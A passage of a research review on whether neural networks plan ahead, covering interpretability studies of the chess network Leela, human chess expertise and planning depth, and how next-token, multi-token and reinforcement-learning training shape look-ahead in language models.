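- The smaller network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so the reply was fairly obvious.

This left 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the solver sacrificed a piece and the opponent took it. The results therefore apply mainly to difficult sacrifices that Leela gets right, and most of the effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

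In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to take it. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should represent the rook move while choosing the knight move.

### Replacing the hidden state at h4

For activation patching, the researchers made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They picked changes that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected a smaller network's move probabilities, so that crude rules of thumb would be unlikely to explain the difference. They copied hidden states from Leela's run on the changed position into its run on the original, one square and layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. For a move with probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1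 − p)).

In the knight puzzle, they had made the change at h6, and replacing the hidden state at that square mattered most in the early layers. In the late layers, g6 mattered most, because the network uses the hidden state there to score the knight move. In the middle layers, h4, where the rook would land two moves later, mattered most.

The other puzzles followed the same pattern. Replacing the square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move. Replacing that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

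The result alone does not prove that Leela works out what will happen. A strong player might recognise a typical knight sacrifice with a rook ready to join the attack, and play it without calculating. The rook's access to h4 would be part of that pattern, so changing h4 would matter then too. Oddly, the opponent's reply also seems to matter little when it lands on a different square from the first move. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much attention.

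### Attention heads that connect the moves

The attention heads provide better evidence. Jenner and colleagues found that 22 of Leela's 360 heads attend mainly to squares a knight could reach, 27 do the same for bishops, and 29 for rooks. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after a future move.

In the knight puzzle, the test would block the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except d4, where the rook starts. Leela could still represent the move to h4, but not what the rook would attack from there. The researchers ran this test on puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move. In 60% of them, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Blocking heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect. These results are harder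 to explain as recognition of a familiar position, because the intervention specifically removes the consequences of the later move.

Another head, number 12 in layer 12, carries information in the opposite direction, from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set one of this head's attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less, so Leela presumably has other ways of connecting the moves. When the first two moves landed on different squares, the head's other weights mattered more than this one.

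Leela seems to meet only one of Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for latent planning. The representation of the rook move leads Leela to choose the knight move that prepares for it, which is backward planning. But that representation can't cause the rook move itself, because Leela, unlike a language model, can't access its earlier hidden states and has to compute the move again in the next position.

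### A probe for the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the square of the third move, given the square of the first. The probe gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U hᵧ) · (V h₁) + c

Here hᵧ is the hidden state at y, h₁ is the hidden state at the square of the first move, and U, V and c are learned. The attention head in layer 12 compares pairs of squares in much the same way. The probe's prediction is the square with the highest score, and a second probe then predicts which square the piece will come from.

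After layer 12, the probe identified the right square in 92% of the test puzzles. Its accuracy was 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe can't be solving the puzzles itself from the position of the pieces. The 92% figure depends on the choice of puzzles, though, since nobody could predict the third move so well if the opponent had several good replies. A comparison with a trained but weaker network would also have been useful, because such a network represents a lot about the current position but can't solve the puzzle.

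### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play, and mainly its third move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same network to study the fifth and seventh moves. The puzzles included 2,200 with lines of seven moves, where the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

Replacing the square of the fifth move affected Leela's first move in most types of puzzle. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat more accurate than probes of a random network. Cruz concludes that Leela takes account of moves up to the seventh, and that this is probably close to its limit.

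How much a later move matters depends on which squares the moves land on. Suppose the solver moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the solver's next move goes to a different square. Leela responds strongly to this pattern whether it occurs at moves one to three or at moves three to five. The head in layer 12 also carries information from the fifth move back to the first. It matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when the line does not.

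Cruz then took 609 positions in which two first moves were roughly equally good and Leela gave each a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. This suggests that Leela compares at least two lines, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single solution.

Reusing one mechanism at different points in a line could mean that Leela has a general method for looking ahead, or that it recognises the same tactical pattern wherever it occurs. Cruz says he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

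### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not find out whether it ever looks ahead correctly and still plays the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues looked for such cases by adapting the logit lens to read off which move the network favoured at each layer. The moves generally improved from layer to layer. When used as players, the first layer had a rating of 609, the second-last 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

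In some puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output was a different move. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 after applying nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 solved ones. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. In 46%, the best line ended in checkmate.

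An intermediate layer might have favored the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Probes identified that square in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one puzzle that Leela got wrong, it gave the winning move a final probability of 5.8%, and zeroing the single weight in layer 12 reduced this to 1.0%. The look-ahead still supported the right move, but something else outweighed it.

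Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play caused this. Using measures from the chess program Stockfish, they found that late layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on limiting the opponent's threats. To test this explanation, they steered Leela at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

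This figure probably overstates how many finished solutions the preference for safety had suppressed. The answers to these puzzles are mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, so making Leela more aggressive should help even when it has not worked out the line. With the same steering on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Because the forgotten puzzles improved more, and steering in random directions did not produce a comparable improvement, the preference for safety is probably part of the explanation.

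The researchers also checked whether Leela's behavior on the forgotten puzzles matched its training target. They ran the search used in training on these puzzles, and it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the winning move. So Leela had failed to match the search in these positions, perhaps because safe moves are usually right in ordinary games.

These findings support Jenner and colleagues' claim that Leela looks ahead, since the same signs appeared in puzzles chosen because Leela failed to solve them. But they also make it harder to infer behaviour from look-ahead. A researcher who found the rook move at h4 in the middle layers could not conclude that Leela would play the knight move. Similarly, a language model might represent a suitable rhyme at the line break and then end the line with another word.

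### Pattern recognition and search in human experts

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether strong chess players mainly recognise good moves or mainly work them out. In a study published in 1946, Adriaan de Groot had players think aloud while choosing a move. The strongest players chose better moves, but he found little evidence that they looked further ahead. They were much better at remembering a position from a game after seeing it for a few seconds.

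William Chase and Herbert Simon followed up on this finding in 1973. A master rebuilt real positions from memory far better than weaker players, but lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon concluded that experts have stored many familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* gives the typical size of a chunk as three or four pieces, and explains that players link the stored patterns to typical moves. A master who recognises a pattern may therefore think of a good move immediately.

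Dennis Holding objected that this account neglected search, in which a player imagines a move, the opponent's reply and her own next move, and then judges the resulting position. *Pattern recognition makes search possible*, a reply to his 1992 criticisms, accepts that the original theory underestimated the size of chunks and how readily experts store information in long-term memory. It rejects his other objections and argues that his own theory lacks key mechanisms.

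Both sides have also cited the effects of time pressure. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster played only slightly below his usual rating when he faced about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He had little time to look ahead, so he must have relied heavily on recognition. But this evidence comes from one exceptional player, who may also have searched unusually fast. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later compared grandmasters' errors at different playing speeds and argued that search plays a larger role. Gobet disputed this in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

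The two explanations are compatible. Gobet, a leading defender of pattern recognition, reported with Guillermo Campitelli in 2004 that skilled players search more and deeper. Gobet had already proposed in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) that large stored patterns make search easier, partly by compensating for what fades from a player's mental image of the board. Researchers still dispute how much of an expert's strength comes from the extra search and how much from the knowledge that guides it.

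### Measuring planning depth in a simpler game

Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to predict individual players' moves. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a row. The game still has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

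Researchers fitted a computer model to each person's choices. The model evaluates a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row, sometimes omits a feature, and builds a tree of the most promising continuations. Planning depth is the length of the best sequence of moves in that tree. In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41% of their moves, far more than random guessing would. In another experiment, it predicted to some extent which squares players looked at.

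Thirty people then played the computer over five sessions. Their planning depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features. Their ratings rose by 90 points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

When the researchers limited the time per move to 5, 10 or 20 seconds, people planned further ahead the more time they had, as speakers seem to do. But they did not play better, perhaps because they also overlooked more features.

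The model fits best with a depth of four to six moves, but van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking this literally. People reported looking fewer moves ahead, and earlier studies also found lower numbers. The model plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after further search no longer affects its choice. A version that stops sooner gives a lower depth. The increase in depth with practice is more reliable than the absolute number, because it appeared under several versions of the model.

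Another study shows how much such estimates depend on the task and the model. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, asked people about 121 board games, almost all new to them. A model that looked only one step ahead explained 81% of the variation in 238 people's judgments of the likely outcome before playing, while a model of expert play, with a depth of about five, explained 65%. The one-step model also generally captured how people chose their first moves. Yet van Opheusden's participants had an estimated depth of roughly five in their first session.

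The memory results from four-in-a-row suggest a way to reconcile search with pattern recognition. Better players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. van Opheusden and colleagues propose that experts recognise these features more quickly, so they can examine more positions in the same time and look further ahead. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) call the study a contribution to an important debate but describe the game as relatively simple. Chess has many features that players learn only through long experience or teaching, so knowledge may account for more of the difference between experts and beginners in chess than in four-in-a-row.

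### From chess moves to text

Leela's training gave it an unusually strong incentive to look ahead. The search had examined many continuations before producing each set of visit counts, and Leela had to predict those counts in a single pass. A language model learns mostly from human writing, where the next word may show little sign that the author thought carefully about the end of the sentence. Leela therefore shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead, but not that training on text will make it do so. Jenner and colleagues say that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

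For each position, the training data gave the share of search visits each move received but left out the lines the search had explored. The network apparently developed its own representation of later moves because this helped it reproduce the search's choices. Learning to predict the winner may also have contributed, since the move and winner predictions share layers. Training a model to copy a planner's decisions can therefore lead it to look ahead internally, even if the data omit the planner's reasoning.

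It is less clear whether human decisions would have the same effect. Researchers could train a network of the same design on recorded games between people, without search, and repeat the experiments with h4. Human players look ahead less consistently than a tree search and make more mistakes, but their moves depend partly on what they expect to happen next. If the network represented the rook move before choosing the knight move, the result would be a closer parallel to a language model learning from human authors.

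## What next-token training rewards

A language model learns from text by predicting each token from the ones before it. For every token, the training software computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "accountant" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The software adds up the losses and computes the gradient, which is how much the total would change with each of the model's parameters. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the total.

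Next-token training rewards more than finding the next word. Each loss concerns only one token, but a hidden state also affects the losses at later positions, because attention makes it available there.

### How a later word trains an earlier hidden state

Take the three-token text "Spiders have eight". The model predicts "have" from "Spiders", then "eight" from "Spiders have", so the total loss is

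L = −log p(have | Spiders) − log p(eight | Spiders have)

Suppose the hidden state at "Spiders" contains an amount f of a feature for having eight legs. The feature doesn't help to predict "have", which can follow the name of any animal. At "have", attention copies half of the feature from "Spiders", and each unit that arrives raises the score of "eight" by 1. If "eight" currently has a probability of 0.2, a small rise in its score lowers the loss by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 times that rise. The effect of f on the total loss is therefore

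∂L/∂f = 0 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.4

The negative sign means that more of the feature would lower the loss, so training changes the parameters to make the model compute more of it at "Spiders", before it is useful. This would happen even if the feature made "have" slightly harder to predict. If that effect added 0.1, the sum would still be negative, at −0.3.

The signal becomes small once the model predicts "eight" well, however it does so. At a probability of 0.99, the signal is only −0.005. So if the model learns another way to predict "eight" at the last moment, training does little to make it prepare at "Spiders".

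Predicting later words can also help a model predict the next token. In the accountant sentence, for example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun. Suppose the text so far makes "accountant" 60% likely, and "auditor" and "bookkeeper" 20% each. The best prediction for the article is then 80% "an" and 20% "a". Training rewards a model for taking several possible nouns into account, while a speaker has to settle on one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break would be consistent with a prediction based on several possible words.

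The text is fixed during training, so a model gains nothing by choosing an early word that would make a later one easier to reach. It learns to lead up to a later word only as far as the people who wrote its training text did so, and only where it can guess what they were leading up to.

### Direct, pre-cached and shared signals

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the gradient according to how it relates to one hidden state, at position i and a given layer:

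total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from predicting the next token and passes through this hidden state. The pre-cached part also passes through it but comes from predicting later tokens. The shared part takes any route that avoids it. To write this in symbols, let Lⱼ be the loss for the token after position j, and let Lⱼ* be the same loss with a block that stops the gradient from passing through the hidden state:

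- direct = ∇(Lᵢ − Lᵢ*)
- pre-cached = Σ ∇(Lⱼ − Lⱼ*), summed over all later positions j > i
- shared = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, summed over all positions

The starred terms cancel when the three parts are added, leaving the gradient of the total loss. For the feature at "Spiders", the direct part is zero, and the pre-cached part strengthens the feature.

A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature it learns in one context can also appear in others. Suppose the training data include a table with the entry "Spiders 8". There, a feature for eight legs helps the model predict the next token. Once the model has learned to compute that feature at "Spiders", it will probably also compute it in "Spiders have eight legs", where the next word is "have". So a model may hold information about a later word even if training never rewarded it for preparing that word.

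Rofin and colleagues measured the three parts of the gradient in a small transformer that they trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The model represented these squares too, though less accurately than the others. The researchers repeated the training and tracked how much each part moved the features towards their final form. For the squares that didn't affect the next move, the direct part had no reliable effect, but the other two did. The shared part contributed more (95% confidence interval 2.93 to 9.91) than the pre-cached part (0.55 to 3.05).

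### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

The term "pre-caching" comes from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024), which proposes two explanations for why researchers can often read later tokens from a model's hidden states. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something irrelevant to the next token because it will help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

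To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they invented myopic training, which stops the gradient of each token's loss from reaching the hidden states at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use its earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts them to help predict later tokens. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough. The difference in loss between the two models, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

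They first tried an artificial task in which preparation should pay off. At each step n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, it has to output xₙ. If it is on, it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A model with two layers can compute each sine when its number arrives and add the sines up later. If it doesn't compute them in advance, it has to compute ten sines in a single layer.

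The ordinary models learned to prepare. Their losses were between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models' were between 0.97 and 1.26, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1.26. Probes also found the sine of each number in the hidden state at that number's own position. They found it even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so the model never needed about 90% of the sines it computed.

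With ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit. The researchers also trained a model that read the ordinary model's earlier hidden states but used all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions very little.

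They then continued training existing models from the open Pythia family, using sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models. This agrees with the couplet experiments, in which larger models generally showed more signs of planning.

A small average gap can hide a large effect on a few tokens. If pre-caching lowered the loss by 3 on one token in a hundred, such as the last word of a rhyming line, the average loss would fall by only 0.03. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for long plans.

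Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap, 3.29 against 2.53, in tiny models trained on children's stories. This is surprising if pre-caching grows with model size. The gap is possibly larger because they blocked the gradient at a different point. In Wu's version, a model can still learn what to fetch from earlier hidden states. Rofin's version also prevents later losses from training the step that prepares those states for attention, so the myopic models may have been worse at using earlier text as well as at preparing for later text. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in myopic and ordinary models, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching.

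### Where look-ahead comes from in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model to track its gradients would be very expensive, so Rofin and colleagues estimated the balance between pre-cached and direct influence in a finished one, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

Q = total change in predictions of later tokens / change in prediction of the next token

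Q is high for features that matter mainly for later tokens and low for features that matter mainly for the next token. Features with a very high or very low Q were more likely to concern computer code and other formal text.

The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one from a single hidden state. At every distance, the map relied more on features with a low Q. If pre-caching explained look-ahead, it should have relied most on those with a high Q. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis and conclude that look-ahead does not come from implicit planning.

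The result is good evidence about where most of the readable information on later tokens comes from in that model, but weaker evidence against planning. When a model has a feature for "accountant" at "is" and uses it to choose "an", removing that feature changes the next prediction. The feature could therefore have a low Q and count as direct, even though using "accountant" to choose "an" is what Hanna and Ameisen mean by backward planning. They say that some earlier work, including Wu's, covers only representations that don't help with the next token.

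Q also describes the finished model, in which a feature that matters mainly for the next token may have developed earlier in training because it helped predict later ones. Because the map was trained on a broad collection of text, it will mostly reflect ordinary cases in which a topic makes several coming words easier to guess, and only to a small extent rhymes and other places where planning is likely.

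### When the correct answer is already supplied

During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have output different ones. This procedure is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that it can prevent a model from learning to look ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish their argument from a more familiar one about accumulating errors. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens. But it has still learned to predict the next token well, and a program that checked its output and backtracked might get a good plan out of it. Their concern is that a model may never learn to predict the right next token.

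Their example is a path-finding puzzle in which several arms lead away from a starting point. A small version might list these connections in random order:

5→1, 7→3, 9→4, 7→5, 1→8, 3→9

The model has to find a path from 7 to 8, and the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. The only real decision is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 5. The puzzle is easy to solve backward, because only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 5.

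Under teacher forcing, the model receives "7, 5" and has to predict "1". It can find the connection that begins with 5 and copy the number at the other end, without using the goal. It can predict "8" the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Once the model has learned the cheat, its losses on the later numbers are close to zero, so these numbers, like "eight" at a probability of 0.99, provide almost no signal that would encourage preparation. Only the loss on the first choice can still teach the model to work backwards, and partial progress doesn't reduce that loss. A model that traces only two of three steps correctly does no better than one that guesses. If each of l steps could use any of c operations, there are cˡ combinations to search.

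Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 such puzzles each: a small transformer, a pretrained version of GPT-2, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The models fit their training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles with d arms they were right only about 1/d of the time, as if guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

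Training the models to give the path in reverse solved the problem, so they were able to learn the steps. Replacing the correct earlier answers with uninformative tokens makes the cheat impossible. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories cause similar trouble. A novelist may need to decide on a character's past before writing the conflict that this past will later resolve. A model that sees the conflict and the past can learn to write a suitable resolution without learning how to set one up. They expect such a model to invent conflicts arbitrarily and then force an ending on them. They did not test this, and admit that doing so would be difficult.

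### How general the failure is

Teacher forcing can teach the path-finding puzzle with small changes. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) showed this for alternative versions of the task. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gave several methods that work with standard language models. One method hides some of the correct earlier numbers during training or replaces them with random ones. Another mixes the arms together while keeping the connections within each arm in order.

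Frydenlund's explanation is that a model needs easier parts of the task to learn from. When the first two numbers of the answer are hidden, the model has to trace part of the path back from the goal to predict the third. This gives it practice at the steps it needs for the first choice. The original puzzle doesn't provide this practice because it contains only one decision. In his view, the claim that next-token training is insufficient for planning is therefore unfounded, or at least extremely limited. However, the modified training worked less well as he added arms or made them longer, so it doesn't establish that models can learn to look far ahead.

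*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the puzzle is a special case. On a two-armed version, models with ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy no matter how much data they got. When the path branched at every step, so that copying the next connection no longer worked, ordinary training began to succeed and improved with more data or a larger model.

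Most text probably resembles the branching puzzle more than the original one. Some choices, such as "an", depend on the next word, while others depend on how the sentence or chapter ends, and a model can learn from the easier ones first. Still, the failure on the original puzzle shows that a model may not learn to look ahead even when it could represent the solution and doing so would improve its predictions.

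### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is another way to encourage look-ahead. At each position t, the model predicts each of the next k tokens, with a separate output for each distance m, and the loss is the average over the distances:

loss at t = −(1/k) × Σ log pₘ(token t + m | tokens 1 to t), for m = 1 to k

When k is 1, this is ordinary next-token training. These experiments use the extra outputs only for training, and the finished model still produces one token at a time.

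*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) also compared the two kinds of training, using puzzles with paths of four or six points, including the start and the goal. In Countdown, one of Huang's tasks, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every condition in a list holds.

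| Task | Study | Next-token accuracy | Multi-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed puzzle | Huang and colleagues | 50% | 100% |
| Countdown | Huang and colleagues | 60% | 65% |
| 3-SAT | Huang and colleagues | 10% | 87% |
| Short paths | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | 92% | 88% |
| Long paths | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | 60% | 85% |

For the two-armed puzzle, predicting two tokens was enough. The Countdown and 3-SAT figures are for seven, the largest number tried.

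Huang and colleagues explain the improvement by analysing a two-layer model on a puzzle where each path runs from a start through a middle point to a goal. At the start, the extra output has to predict the goal, which is two tokens ahead and already stated in the prompt. This trains the first layer to attend to the goal, so the second layer only needs to find the connection that leads into the goal. With ordinary training, both layers must learn their parts together from a single signal. Huang and colleagues saw the same attention patterns in an eight-layer model on larger puzzles.

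Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also measured how much information a prompt's hidden states carry about the model's later choices. They compressed each set of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes and counted how often the codes occurred together. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth ten tokens after the first generated one. On the path-finding puzzles it stayed high, and for short paths the prompt's hidden states carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The planning horizon apparently depends on what the task requires. However, this method, like a probe, can't show whether the model uses the information.

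Each of these puzzles had two correct paths and one decoy. With next-token training on short paths, the prompt's hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model didn't choose as with the decoy. On long paths, the ratio was only 1.45 with next-token training and 1.82 with multi-token training. One would expect a model that has learned to forecast several possible continuations to keep both correct paths available.

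Having two correct paths also makes accuracy on long paths harder to interpret. If the decoy leaves from the same starting point, a model that picks a branch at random and follows it will be right about 67% of the time. In that case, the next-token model may have reached 60% without any useful look-ahead, which would fit Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument. Across all their experiments, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

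*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several multi-token training methods made models significantly worse at predicting the next token, and suggests that these methods may lead models to encode information useful only over short distances. The benefit of multi-token training is therefore clearest on puzzles where one early choice depends on a distant goal. These studies don't show whether it makes a model plan a rhyme or an argument further ahead.

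### Learning from text that people have revised

A model trained on human writing won't necessarily plan about as far ahead as people do, because a finished text doesn't show how far ahead its author was planning when she wrote each word. A model reading Keith Holyoak's poem, for instance, would predict "laughter" better if it could guess that the stanza would end in "sifter".

Revision creates many dependencies of this kind. A novelist can plant a clue in chapter one after finding the solution in chapter twenty, and a textbook author usually knows how a proof ends before writing its first line. Each may have planned only a little at a time while drafting, but the published text reads as though the author had known the end from the beginning. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the published text, so it can reward planning further ahead than any author managed in a single attempt.

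Leela learned to look ahead by training on the results of a search, without the search itself. Training a language model on revised text is partly similar, because the text is the result of a search through drafts that usually aren't in the training data.

This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental finding, and the incentive may be weak. The model can use a later event only if it can guess that event from the text so far, and a good mystery makes the solution hard to guess. Training also rewards the model for allowing for several endings, not for choosing one, as with the article before "accountant". Much of what people write online is hardly revised. The studies of training above didn't compare edited with unedited text, so they can't show how large the effect is. A direct test would be to train two similar models, one on first drafts and the other on the published versions,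 and compare how early each represents a later word.

### Rewarding the whole output

Developers often train a language model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. In a common family of methods, called policy gradient, the change in the parameters is proportional to

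R × Σ ∇ log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

where R is the score, often measured relative to the average, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the answer.

Suppose a model writes ten couplets and receives a reward for each one that rhymes. Training then makes the early words of the second line in each successful couplet more likely, along with the rhyme itself. Openings that make a rhyme easier to reach will tend to appear in more of the successful couplets, so they will become more common. Next-token training doesn't reward openings for making a later rhyme easier, because the earlier words are already fixed. Reinforcement learning could therefore encourage backward planning even where human writers did none, and there is no obvious reason the model would plan only as far ahead as humans do.

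The model could also earn the reward without a longer latent plan. It could learn stock phrases that rhyme easily, or get better at finding a rhyme at the last moment. If it can write out its reasoning first, it could put the plan in the text and have less need for one in its hidden states.

*h1* (2025) tests whether reinforcement learning can train a model to solve longer problems. The researchers combined existing problems into longer ones and increased the difficulty during training. The resulting model outperformed one trained with reinforcement learning on the standard problems, even when each had 128 attempts. *h1* concludes that the training taught capabilities the original model lacked. This is evidence of better reasoning over many steps, but the experiment counted solved problems and did not examine latent planning.

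*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) is a theoretical study that attributes the short-range, reactive planning of early language models to next-token training. It describes OpenAI's o1 models, which learned through reinforcement learning, as a major advance. It also analyses Q-learning, in which a model learns to estimate how much reward will eventually follow from each possible step, and considers it a promising way to produce plans that are both accurate and varied. Its argument concerns success at planning tasks, which may not require a plan in the hidden states.

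The comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models are more relevant because they measured latent planning, but their results were mixed. Instruction tuning can also combine reinforcement learning with training on example answers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of rewarding whole outputs. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare the same model just before and just after reinforcement learning, and prevent both versions from writing out a plan before they answer.

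## Comparing the measures of planning in people and in models

Mark Smith and Linda Wheeldon found that people start speaking later when the first phrase contains a second noun, and concluded that speakers plan a phrase ahead. When researchers report finding a rhyme eight tokens ahead in a language model, they usually mean that a probe can read the rhyme from a hidden state, or that changing the hidden state changes the rhyme. Converting tokens into words would not make these results comparable, because the first concerns work that delays speech, while the second concerns whether information is present or has an effect.

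| Tested | Study | Unit | Method | What counts as evidence | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ferreira and Swets | Digits of a sum | Onset latency | A harder later digit delays the start | Wording of the answer |
| People | Griffin | Nouns | Onset latency | A later noun with several names delays the start | Sentence frame |
| People | Momma and colleagues | Verb | Distractor words | A distractor related to the last word delays the start | Picture |
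| People | Garrett | Words between two swapped elements | Collected slips | A later word or sound comes out early | Nothing |
| Models | Hanna and Ameisen, on "an accountant" | Tokens | Removing and strengthening features | The article changes | Prompt |
| Models | Lindsey and colleagues, on rhyme | Words in a line | Suppressing and adding features | The last word and the words before it change | First line |
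| Models | Maar and colleagues, on rhyme | Rhyme family | Steering | The rhyme changes, and the line leads up to it | First line |
| Models | Ma and Rui | Position of the rhyme information | Probes and activation patching | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | First line except its last word |
| Models | Dong and colleagues | A property of the whole answer | Probes | The probe beats chance | Type of request |
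| Models | Jenner and colleagues | Chess moves | Activation patching | Disturbing a later move's square makes the right first move less likely | Position except for one small change |

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims that such studies can make: that a system represents a possible future, that it works out that future while choosing, and that the representation guides the choice. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Probes can provide evidence for the first claim, and patching and steering can provide evidence for the third. Onset latencies come closest to testing the second because they reflect the time spent working out the future.

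### Delays before speech and layers before a token

Because a standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, it has no onset delay that grows with planning.

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) mentions some exceptions. Pause tokens give a model extra computation before its next real token, and recurrent-depth models repeat a block of layers a variable number of times. If a recurrent-depth model could set its own number of repetitions, a researcher could check whether it uses more before a sentence with a difficult last noun. That would be a fairly close counterpart to the experiments with sums.

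In a standard model, the layers might stand in for time. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Lepori, 2025) tested 20 open models in six domains. Measures of human processing were easier to predict using both the final output and the way a prediction developed from layer to layer than using the final output alone. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that the layer at which a model settles on a word predicts how long people take to read it.

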